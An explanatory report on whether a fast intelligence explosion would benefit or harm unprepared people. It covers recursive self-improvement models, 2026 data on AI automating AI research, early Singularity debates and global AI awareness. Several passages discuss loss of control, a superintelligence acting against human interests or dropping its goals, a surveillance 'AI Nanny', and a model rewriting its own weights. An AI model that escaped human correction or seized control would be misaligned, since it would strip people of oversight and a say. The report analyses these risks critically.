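# Would a rapid intelligence explosion be good or bad for people who are not prepared for it?

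## What is a rapid intelligence explosion, and what would it mean to be unprepared for one?

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, so that advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. The expected result is superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every kind of intellectual work. The Singularity is an older name for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and the break in human affairs expected to follow it. The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence counts as fast if it takes months or less, and slow if it takes many years. People are unprepared for a fast transition if they do not see it coming or could not cope with it if they did. Whether it would be good or bad for them depends partly on how the feedback loop works and partly on what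 kind of preparation they lack.

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965, imagining an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, and Good expected that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Ord (2026) spells out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this process repeats, which Good left implicit. Each system builds a successor that is better than itself at building the next one.

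I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think he drew that conclusion too quickly. "Recursive self-improvement" is the current name for the loop. Even if machines can build their own successors, progress can slow down when each improvement is harder to find than the last, or when an input other than intelligence runs short.

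### How the loop runs

Current versions of the argument start from a large number of AI systems that are good at AI research, which is a more modest premise than a machine that outdoes everyone at everything. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent statement, written by a group that includes people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It concentrates on software: algorithms, training data, code and research procedures. A developer can use better software almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

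A developer trains a system that can do some research tasks, then assigns those tasks to many copies of it running on computers the company already has. The copies find better algorithms or data, and the developer uses these to train a successor. The successor handles more of the tasks, does them better, or costs less to run. The same computers can now do more and better research, so the next improvements come sooner.

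Chan and colleagues estimate the size of that staff from computing power. OpenAI alone has enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one). In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Treating that as one researcher's working day gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need no more computing power to run than today's systems, which are not yet expert-level, so it is better read as a rough indication of scale than as a forecast.

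### Returns to research effort

A bigger research staff finds improvements faster, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The balance between these effects is called the returns to research effort, or r, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. Once AI does all the research, doubling software quality also doubles the effective research staff, so r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. If r is below 1, doubling the staff less than doubles quality, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate. As long as r stays above 1, each doubling of quality takes less time than the one before.

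The mathematics is short. Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality A as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is research labour, λ measures how much additional labour helps and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Full automation makes E proportional to A. Substituting, the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as A rises only if λ is larger than β, and r is the ratio λ/β. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent in dA/dt = kA^r. The two quantities cross 1 together and otherwise differ.)

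The values come from earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Software advances now double training efficiency roughly every 4.5 months, so successive doublings would take 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today, and what now takes a year would take about five weeks. This is the source of the claim that the pace could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. The claim holds only if r stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

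That figure may be unreliable, because the model stops making sense less than two months after the tenfold mark. If the doublings continued for ever, they would take just under 19 months in total, and software quality would then be infinite. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such equations break down in the limit, and that economists have checked them only against growth of a few per cent a year.

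The estimates of r are also uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90% range extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published authors to approximate research labour, and their data come from years when computing power was growing fast, which probably makes software's contribution look larger than it was. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. On this evidence, acceleration after full automation looks more likely than not, and the 17-month figure is an illustration of what an r above 1 would mean.

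### What could slow it down

Chan and colleagues name four frictions: diminishing returns, which r already measures; shortages of computing power and data; tasks that resist automation; and processes that take a long time no matter who runs them.

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited evidence available suggests that software improvements alone cannot produce an explosion. Nobody knows yet whether experiments must grow this way, because researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at full scale, though they already extrapolate successfully from very small ones. Training data could also limit progress, since the supply of internet text will probably grow too slowly to support even the current rate after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers get round this by having models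 generate attempts and learn from the successful ones. This works much less well in biology, where checking an answer can require a slow and expensive experiment.

There is theory about tasks that resist automation, but hardly any data. Economists have shown that automating the remaining work fast enough could in principle overcome the bottlenecks these tasks create, but they can't say which tasks will continue to resist automation.

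Ord gives the closest mathematical treatment of how long each round takes, which he calls the generation time. A training run can last three months or more. If rounds cannot be shortened below some minimum length, only a finite number fit into any period, so growth cannot become infinite in that period, however large the gain in each round. Ord thinks growth could plausibly be exponential at the speed of human research, then accelerate to rising growth rates as machines take over the slow steps, then be exponential again at a much higher machine speed, and finally level off. A minimum length therefore rules out infinite growth at month 19, but it still allows a tenfold pace. For people who have to live through the change, the speed and length of the machine-speed phase matter much more than whether growth could ever become infinite.

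*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, November 2026) argues that the need for physical experiments would also slow a transition, however intelligent the system is. Intelligence helps an agent choose which hypothesis to test, the paper argues, but doesn't shorten the test itself. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time to master a physical domain and 9.4 to master a digital one. That gap largely reflects his assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one.

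Luuk also uses an unusually strict standard of speed, in which "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks and "slow" means months to years. A six-month transition would be consistent with his argument but still far quicker than most governments can legislate. He concedes that the limit is weaker in purely digital domains, and AI research is mostly digital. His argument therefore applies more to how quickly superintelligence could change medicine, factories and other physical work than to how quickly it could appear. Cunningham and colleagues reach a related conclusion from economics. They think that in the near term, a runaway acceleration is more likely in narrow, easily checked skills such as programming and mathematics than in all skills at once. Such an explosion would affect ordinary people through office work and computer security some time before it brought them new drugs.

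### Where things stand in late 2026

AI systems now do a large share of the labour in AI research but supply few of its central ideas. Anthropic reports, in figures cited by Chan and colleagues, that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, by the company's own count, AI did 1% of its research work with people supervising only in broad terms, and by August that share had reached 26%.

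OpenAI published comparable numbers on 18 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. Agents managed 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the coding for the systems that run finished models. The researchers responsible for initial training credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but some of them described ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, that had emerged in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant.

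METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI is speeding up AI development, with access to confidential research and unreleased models. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before (Știrile ProTV, *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*). It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with high uncertainty, and found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle in the year ahead. It also judged that AI cannot yet make very significant, fully autonomous contributions to the core stages of training. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, shortly before selling shares to the public. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 80% estimate,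 which is a good reason to treat it with caution.

Even taken at face value, a doubled pace is not an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues examine whether progress would keep accelerating if the company stopped adding people and computers. They measure capability with an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider an overestimate. Even a fourfold gain, spread over 16 points, comes to only about 9% a point. These figures suggest that AI is speeding up AI research, but not yet enough for the acceleration to sustain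 itself.

The margin is smaller than it looks, because the 15% threshold assumes a return to research of exactly 1. With a return of 1.4, close to the average that Chan and colleagues use, the threshold drops to about 11%, though the comparison is rough because the two teams measure the return differently. Cunningham and colleagues also believe that the gain per point has been rising, and their calculation dates from September, before METR's findings.

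Published research on systems that directly improve themselves gives less cause for excitement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at making them, but that no study yet establishes reliably accelerating improvement. A preprint from November shows how early the work is. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a mid-sized model edited the numbers that store what it has learned and raised its score on mathematics problems from 57.2% to at most 63.8%. Every session started again from the original model, so the gains did not accumulate.

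### Five ways to be unprepared

People are unprepared if they lack any of five things: awareness, savings or capital, working institutions, defences, and a say in decisions. Someone can have some of these and lack others. For example, an engineer at an AI company may know precisely what is coming but have only three months' rent saved.

Awareness means knowing about the change early enough to act. Reading the news carefully may not be enough, because companies use their most capable systems internally before anyone else sees them. Chan and colleagues warn that much of AI research could become automated without outsiders noticing. METR's redacted report is a small example of this difficulty. In this respect, nearly everyone outside a handful of companies, including members of parliament, is unprepared to some degree.

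Savings help a household cover what it loses while moving from an old livelihood to a new one. Capital, such as shares or land, gives its owner a claim on the gains if machines take over work that people once did for wages. Someone with a year's savings and no capital could get through the transition but have no such claim on the gains.

Working institutions are the courts, regulators, legislatures and welfare offices that people depend on when they cannot solve a problem alone. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) illustrate the strain on them with a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They add that human thinking and official timetables would not speed up with the technology. It would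 feel as though technology had kept its usual pace but everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A milder version of the problem has already occurred. In the United States, a key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

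Defences protect people against what others, or AI systems themselves, might do with new capabilities, but attack and defence may not accelerate equally. In computer security, both sides can use AI, so protection might keep up. Chan and colleagues point out that in biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be given to each person. Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests, and it is hard to think of any defence against it that a private person could buy.

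Having a say in decisions means having some influence over whether the loop runs, how fast it runs, and who gets the results. Most people have that influence through elections, markets and the law. These work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest, and Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion would let some actor do so.

Households can build savings, and to some extent awareness, on their own. People have or lack institutions, defences and a say collectively, so a rich, well-informed person in a badly governed country is still unprepared in ways that money does not fix.

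### Three comparisons in one question

Asking whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad for unprepared people mixes three comparisons: an explosion with no explosion, a fast transition with a slow one, and unprepared people with prepared people in the same event. These comparisons can have different answers.

Suppose everyone starts with 10 units of welfare, and an explosion raises the unprepared to 12 and the prepared to 100. The unprepared are better off than before, but they are also left behind, having gone from equality to about an eighth of what the others have. The 12 must already account for any harm from living alongside people with 100, such as rents the unprepared can no longer pay or politicians who no longer need their votes.

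Disproportionate harm here means a larger loss, or a larger risk of loss, for the unprepared. It does not occur in this example because nobody loses anything. It also would not occur if humans lost control of superintelligence and everybody died, since the prepared and the unprepared would both fall from 10 to 0. The unprepared could therefore suffer a catastrophe even if they fare no worse than others, and they could gain even if they fall behind.

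To compare an explosion with none, the right baseline is the welfare that the unprepared would have reached without it, not today's 10. If ordinary progress would have taken them to 15 over the same period, an explosion that takes them to 12 leaves them 3 units worse off, even though their lives have improved.

A fast transition should also be compared with a slow one, which could deliver much the same technology later. A slow transition might leave the unprepared better off by giving them time to retrain, save and vote. But some sick people might die waiting for treatments that a fast transition would have brought in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that very rapid progress would pose distinctive challenges, but they explicitly do not claim that it would be worse than progress at the usual rate. Judging which pace is better requires weighing the evidence that institutions cannot keep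 up against the benefits of getting the technology sooner.

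## What did the early Singularity writers say about people who were not ready?

The argument over whether a fast transition would be good for people who are not ready began in the 1990s, in conference papers and on email lists that few people read. The writers had no capable AI systems to study, so they reasoned from analogy and from guesses about computing power. Early forms of most current positions appear in these exchanges. Nearly all of them depend on an assumption, which the writers seldom stated, about what a superintelligence would do.

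### Vinge and the Extropians list

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The paper's subtitle, "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", refers to the survival of humanity as a whole. Vinge did not distinguish between people who were ready and people who were not, because he thought the decisive event would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it.

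In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that human competitiveness made the Singularity impossible to prevent, but he believed its initiators could still choose starting conditions less hostile to humans. Everyone else would depend on how well they chose, so an ordinary person could do little to prepare. Vinge thought human extinction was possible and suggested there might be worse outcomes, inviting readers to think about how people treat animals. Workers would be affected earlier, because he expected automation to take over more and more skilled jobs and leave truly productive work to a shrinking elite.

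In September 1998, Vinge's idea was the main topic on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped technology would remove human limits such as ageing. The economist Robin Hanson picked out 15 posts, in which Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) came closer to asking what would happen to people left behind.

Hal Finney, a programmer, argued that unenhanced people might predict enough of a superintelligence's behaviour to live alongside it. He was responding to the common analogy that humans would be to superintelligences as insects are to humans, which seems to imply that humans would be helpless. Finney pointed out that many insects do rather well. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but by avoiding large animals it also avoids people who would catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches thrive in human company. But Finney chose his examples from the insects that are still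 around. Other species have lost their habitats to farming without anyone meaning them harm, and avoiding large animals did not help them.

Finney also thought new ideas might come out of laboratories far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push ahead, some would hang back, and others would try to hold everything together. He called this "social shear", after the strain in a material whose layers slide in different directions, and he did not expect it to end well. Hanson replied that economic growth had long been like this. He said there had always been more ideas than anyone could implement, and the speed at which people could absorb change had always limited growth.

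If Hanson was right, the slow spread of technology from its developers to everyone else helps protect unprepared people, since a technology cannot disrupt their lives before somebody adopts it. But slow adoption does much less to delay an AI company that uses its own software to write better software. Capabilities could then advance quickly inside a few organisations while the rest of society adopted them at the old pace, which is more or less the situation Finney feared.

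Other members of the list thought being left behind might be tolerable. Michael Lorrey described the Singularity as a horizon that nobody ever reaches, because people's own abilities grow as they approach it. This is reassuring only for people whose abilities keep growing. Lorrey expected anyone too many software generations behind to become obsolete, both at work and in the wider culture. He told them not to feel bad, since there would always be "niches and reservations" for people of every level, as there were for those he called savages. He assumed that the people ahead would set such places aside and respect them, though the history of reservations gives little reason to expect that.

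Vinge was less reassuring in his own posts. He wrote that the human mind had been flexible enough to adapt to earlier technological changes, but that the Singularity would very likely be as large a change as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He thought people with enhanced minds might adapt easily, but he did not extend that hope to anyone else.

Damien Sullivan thought superhuman intelligence had already existed for some time, because companies and markets produce things that no individual fully understands, such as a Boeing 747. He attributed the West's lead to mass literacy, reliable contracts and secure property. People elsewhere could understand these arrangements and still be unable to reproduce them. Individuals trickled into the West, and its institutions spread outwards slowly. His example suggests that awareness of a transformation is not enough to let people join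 it, although he was not writing about preparation.

Nobody on the list had much evidence about what a superintelligence would do with the people who remained. Vinge said it was foolish to bet, but he ranked a very fast takeoff as the most likely outcome and no Singularity as the second most likely. Mitchell Porter said he had settled the open questions by flipping a coin. He reported that a superintelligence would not raise humans to its own level, but that it was still uncertain whether it would leave them alone.

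### "Before anyone has time to panic"

In August 1999, a member of an email list asked what people meant by "surviving" the Singularity. Eugene Leitl answered that the times might become too interesting "for monkeys to survive", and that getting there meant crossing "a sea of turmoil". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught programmer of 19 who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, disagreed. He replied on 30 August that getting there would take only a worldwide computer network, some openly available code for a self-improving AI, and a nanotechnology laboratory with poor security and an internet connection. Then "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic", he wrote, adding, "Or at least that's the idea."

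This is the boldest early argument that speed would benefit the unprepared. Much of the harm from a sudden change comes while people are losing their old livelihoods and institutions are trying to catch up. If that period lasts an afternoon, people have hardly any time to lose a job, run out of savings or start a war. Preparation also stops mattering, because a year's savings are no more useful than a week's, and everyone would enter whatever world the superintelligence made at the same time.

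The outcome for the unprepared then depends on whether the superintelligence is benevolent, because the speed that spares them Leitl's turmoil also removes any chance to resist. Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that the AI could rebuild the physical world almost as fast as it could think, which is why his scenario includes a nanotechnology laboratory. If experiments and construction still take time, as Luuk argues, years could pass between the arrival of superintelligence and its benefits, and the unprepared would have to live through them.

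In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out a programme for building a self-improving AI by 2010, or preferably by 2005, but he expected some hardship before the takeoff. He accepted that people can retrain only so fast. He thought the economy of the time was nowhere near that limit, but that AI on his schedule could put enormous stress on the economy. He gave the example of technology that lets 90 million workers support 100 million people. Living standards could rise, the 10 million surplus workers could lose their jobs and starve, or society could employ them on a common project or invent paperwork for them. He believed that the United States was mostly inventing paperwork, and he preferred a mixture of higher living standards and common projects.

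He proposed changing the order in which applications arrived. He wanted developers to speed up stabilising ones, such as AI that teaches, and to avoid speeding up those that would raise productivity fast enough to cause mass unemployment. He also had ideas for economies that could absorb almost any rise in productivity, and said he would pursue them "if we have the spare time". This was a real but small attempt to help people adjust, and he put it under the heading "Miscellaneous".

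Yudkowsky gave the subject so little room because he believed that weapons based on nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, possibly within a decade, and that only a superintelligence could reliably prevent it. If the weapons came first, he wanted to keep some of humanity alive, most likely on a space station, and he ranked the survival of individuals, including himself, below that goal. Compared with extinction, almost any Singularity looks good for people who are not ready, and so does almost any amount of haste. No such weapons had appeared by 2010, and none have since. Without that deadline, the alternative to a fast transition is a slower one, and his argument gives no reason to think the fast one is better for unprepared people.

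### Whom to tell

In 1999 Yudkowsky also published his Future Shock Levels, which classify people by how much of the future they can bear to hear about, from SL0 to SL4. People at SL0 are comfortable with the technology of everyday life, and he put most politicians and journalists in this group. People at SL1 are comfortable with the frontier of existing technology, such as virtual reality. Those at SL2, typically science-fiction fans, can calmly discuss medical immortality and travel between planets. SL3 adds nanotechnology, human-level AI and the copying of minds into computers. People at SL4 can calmly contemplate the Singularity and the disappearance of life as they know it.

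In October 2000, Yudkowsky clarified that the scale should record "what you could take in stride, not what you knew about". By that standard, he joked, followers of New Age beliefs belonged at about SL −3, since pyramids still impressed them. He conceded that almost everyone was instead using the scale to describe what fascinated them.

Writers could use the scale to decide what to tell different audiences. The Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, recommended it as a tool of "memetic engineering", or designing ideas so that they spread, and suggested rewording SL4 ideas to make them friendlier to newcomers. In the plan, Yudkowsky advised writers to avoid jumps of more than two levels. They could tell a science-fiction fan at SL2 about the Singularity, but should start a reader at SL0 with something milder.

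However, a person's level is a poor guide to how well they would cope. *Future shock* is an emotional reaction, and someone who stays calm may still lack savings. The levels may not measure composure well either. *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a later critique, traces them partly to people's habit of picturing a single future. Someone might give molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion a 20% chance each. If he has to describe one future, he rounds every chance down to zero and predicts nothing new, which puts him at SL0. A better-informed person who gives molecular manufacturing a 70% chance includes it and is placed at SL3. The first person's beliefs were no less radical on average, so his low level does not show that he would lose his composure if the technology arrived.

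Yudkowsky's plan applied this thinking to the general public. He listed the people whose reactions would eventually matter, among them politicians, televangelists, the middle class and "truck drivers who've lost their jobs". He wrote that the easiest and safest path would have wealthy supporters in Silicon Valley, no interference from politicians, no television fad about the Singularity, and "citadels of technophobia worrying about something else". He doubted that this was achievable, because it required that nobody outside a technology-loving minority hear about the idea and believe it, and he thought somebody would spread the word sooner or later. He therefore considered the ethics of leaving out "the average guy" to be "somewhat moot".

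Still, he proposed to delay efforts to inform the public until they became necessary or supporters had the resources to handle a controversy. If the project could reach the Singularity without ever becoming a matter of public policy, he thought "maybe we should" let it. He was prepared to evade regulation by moving the work to Australia or China and, if necessary, taking it underground.

Yudkowsky did not think he was proposing to deceive anyone. Introductory articles could leave things out, but their logic and emotional appeal had to stay the same when the reader learned the rest, a rule he called "invariance under the whole story." He contrasted a future in which a group of benevolent, somewhat enhanced people works for the common good with one in which AI-born superintelligences rewrite the solar system molecule by molecule. A writer who believed in the second must never present the first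 as his own view, but could stay vague and let readers picture whatever they could imagine. Yudkowsky thought the two futures had the same benefits, risks and moral structure, and differed only in the amount of future shock.

Yudkowsky's rule fails on consent because it lets writers leave the scale vague. Someone might happily accept a few brilliant scientists but refuse to have the solar system taken apart. The vague version can win that person's support without saying anything false, even though the full version would not.

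Yudkowsky did not want to ask people's permission because he thought even a worldwide vote would probably make matters worse. He argued that how to design the AI's goals was an engineering question, and that making it political would invite everyone to meddle. He distrusted power in general and did not want the board of his own institute to decide either. But leaving the choice to engineers gives them the power, and the choice is not just technical, because an AI's goals determine whose interests it serves. The plan is more democratic about funding. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easy for small donors to contribute because "It's Their Planet Too", but he never extended that principle to decisions.

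### "Singularity free"

Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, and a small movement grew up around it. Its members called themselves Singularitarians, people who worked to bring about the Singularity. In *Singularitarian FAQ*, Gordon Worley answered questions that outsiders asked them. The FAQ is undated but probably from around 2001. Worley refers readers to Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles*, published in 2000, and reports that the earliest predicted dates for a fast takeoff fall between 2005 and 2010.

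Worley expected the Singularity to come "about as close to Utopia as possible", with no more pain and no involuntary death. He thought a self-improving AI built at the time he was writing would very likely turn out hostile, stupid or evil, but he expected that risk to fall significantly within a few years as researchers learned to build "Friendly AI", meaning AI that is reliably benevolent. He still rejected delay because he thought an earlier Singularity would save millions of lives.

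By a rough calculation, this argument works only if a year's delay would have lowered the chance of disaster by less than about one percentage point. Around 2000, a little over 50 million people died each year, out of a world population of about 6 billion. If a good Singularity would have stopped all those deaths at once and a bad one would have killed everybody, a year's delay would have meant about 50 million more deaths, but lowering the chance of disaster by one point would have saved about 60 million lives on average. Worley himself predicted that the risk would fall from "very high" within a few years, which would be far more than a point a year. His best reply is that the research makes AI safer and also brings it closer, so waiting without doing the research would gain nothing. That is a good objection to stopping safety research, but it doesn't justify switching on the AI before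 the research is finished.

Many of the people whose deaths Worley hoped to prevent had never heard of the Singularity, so his case for speed was partly on behalf of the unprepared. Yet he had little patience with them. He wrote that Singularitarians wanted to spread their ideas only to people who could help, and that anyone who did not care about the future now would lose the right to complain if it went badly. He quoted the science-fiction writer James Gunn: "those who ignore the future are destined to be its victims". This view is harsh, especially since the Singularitarians were not trying to warn everyone.

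Worley told frightened readers that they might have "mild future shock", which should pass. He urged those with serious worries to help make the technology safe rather than obstruct the work, so that they could go on living "Singularity free" much as before while others were free to transcend.

The offer to opt out is the most generous proposal any of these writers made for people who did not want the change, but someone would have to enforce it. An Amish farmer can live without a car because the courts protect his title to the land. A person living Singularity free would need similar protection against beings far more capable than any court. Worley proposed that this protection come from the "Sysop", a benevolent superintelligence that would keep order after the Singularity and prevent others from seizing all the matter and energy. The right to refuse the Singularity therefore depends on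 the good will of the superintelligence it produces. Someone who doubts that good will cannot protect himself by opting out, because the people who build the AI will have decided for him.

### Joy, Kurzweil and Goertzel

The debate reached a large audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because small groups could one day use them without the large plants and rare materials that nuclear weapons require. One accident or one malicious person could then harm people everywhere. He wrote that humanity was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", which in this report's terms means he thought practically everyone lacked defences.

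Joy argued that humanity should relinquish the most dangerous technologies and, where necessary, stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. This would protect unprepared people without requiring them to understand or buy anything, a considerable advantage over the Singularitarians' advice. But it would work only if governments could detect cheating and nearly everyone complied. Joy knew verification would be hard, and hoped that inspections and a scientists' code of conduct similar to the Hippocratic oath would help. The features of these technologies that alarmed him also make enforcement harder, since an inspector can find a uranium enrichment plant more easily than a small laboratory.

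The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), addressed a different fear, that the rich would get the benefits and everyone else would be left out. He replied that the rich buy a new technology while it is expensive and works badly, and that it is cheap by the time it works well and eventually costs almost nothing. One of his examples was AIDS drugs, which at first cost tens of thousands of dollars per patient each year and did not work very well. By 2005 they worked reasonably well and cost close to a hundred dollars a year in poor countries. He put the lag between early and late adopters at about a decade and expected it to shrink to two or three years within twenty years.

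The example is less reassuring than Kurzweil made it sound. Generic manufacturers and political pressure did much to lower the price, so technical progress was not the only cause, and millions of Africans died while the drugs existed but were out of reach. Even a lag of two or three years is longer than a fast transition. If whoever gets superintelligence first can use it to acquire land, companies or political control, others will not get these back when a cheap version arrives three years later. Kurzweil's argument applies much better to goods that people consume, such as medicines and software, than to advantages that the first owner can make permanent. Whether the price of AI has followed his pattern needs to be checked against present evidence.

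In a 2012 paper, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had endorsed Yudkowsky's early work, asked whether humanity should build a "Global AI Nanny" to delay the Singularity until people understood it better. The nanny would be a somewhat superhuman AI with worldwide surveillance and control over large numbers of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing more dangerous technologies and help to abolish disease and scarcity. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence, and it would be obliged to hand over power to a more intelligent system within 200 years.

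If it worked, this arrangement would suit the unprepared better than relinquishment or haste, because they would get many of the benefits and have several generations to adapt. But the proposal assumes that engineers could build an AI strong enough to police the world, keep it loyal for up to two centuries, and rely on it to give up power. Engineers who could do all this would already have solved much of the problem that the delay was meant to give them time to solve.

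### Yudkowsky's change of mind

As a teenager, Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence would be benevolent. He thought that moral questions probably had true answers, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them and act on them. On this view, imposing human goals on an AI was unnecessary and might be dangerous. The public's lack of preparation was not a great concern, because the superintelligence would understand people's interests better than they did.

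Yudkowsky abandoned the idea in stages. *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) treated benevolence as something that designers had to build, but he later came to regard this work as inadequate too. In autobiographical essays in 2008, he described how he had come to see intelligence and goals as separate. A mind can be extremely good at achieving its goals without having any that humans would recognise as good. He was appalled that he had been ready to stake everyone's life on the opposite assumption.

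Yudkowsky's view of speed changed far less. When he and Hanson resumed their dispute in late 2008, he still maintained that a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, and Hanson still doubted it. Yudkowsky's later fears were therefore based on much the same course of events as his early hopes. A transition that ends before anyone can panic is merciful if the superintelligence is kind, but it leaves no time to correct a mistake if the superintelligence is not.

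He also became more sympathetic to people who find the future alarming. *Eutopia is Scary* argued that even a good future would shock present-day people dropped into it "without slow adaptation", much as the past's cruelties shock modern readers. In 1999, he had treated this reaction mainly as a problem of presentation, but he now considered it a natural response to a world that had improved in unexpected ways. A benevolent outcome would not remove all the difficulties of a fast transition, because unprepared people could be safe, healthy and rich but still disoriented.

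In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, and wrote that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that broke the rules. He and Nate Soares made the case in a book in 2025. When he was younger, he had drawn up plans to move his project abroad if a government tried to ban AI research, and had hoped that politicians and voters would not be paying attention. He now wanted a ban that no project could escape by moving, which required their attention.

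## Who is unprepared today, and in what ways?

By 2025, most people had heard at least a little about AI. *AI awareness around the world* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on a survey of adults in 25 countries that the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, carried out that spring. Across those countries, a median of 34% had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% had heard a little and 14% had heard nothing at all.

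People in richer countries tend to have heard more about AI. In the United States, where output per person is about $86,000, 47% had heard a lot, compared with 12% in Kenya, where output per person is about $2,200. In Kenya and India, fewer than half had heard even a little. Pew polled no country that the World Bank classes as low-income, so these figures probably overstate how well informed the world is.

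Differences within countries can be just as large. In Japan, which had the highest overall figure at 53%, 77% of adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 39% of those aged 50 and over. In Poland, 68% of people who are online almost constantly had heard a lot about it, compared with 26% of everyone else.

According to BOOM's *India Ranks Lowest in Global Awareness of AI, Pew Survey Finds*, only 14% of Indians had heard a lot about AI, but nearly 89% trusted their country to regulate it effectively, the highest share in the survey. People who trust their government to handle a problem have less reason to prepare for it themselves, which leaves them more exposed if the government isn't preparing.

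People can also hear a lot about AI without being aware of an intelligence explosion. A student who uses a chatbot every day would answer "a lot" even if she had never heard that AI might speed up its own development. The share of people who know about that possibility, take it seriously and could recognise its early signs must be far below 34%.

### Access to the internet and to AI

People who have never been online have few ways to learn about AI and almost none to use it. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion do not. In high-income countries 93% of people are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Women, older people and people in the countryside are more likely to be offline.

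About 24% of people are offline, though about 97% live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network. So at least seven in eight of those offline could connect if they had a phone, the money and the skills. But in low-income countries, only 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan typically costs 6.1% of average income, three times what the ITU considers affordable. The number of people offline fell by roughly 100 million in the past year. At that rate, connecting everyone would take about twenty years, while a fast transition would take months.

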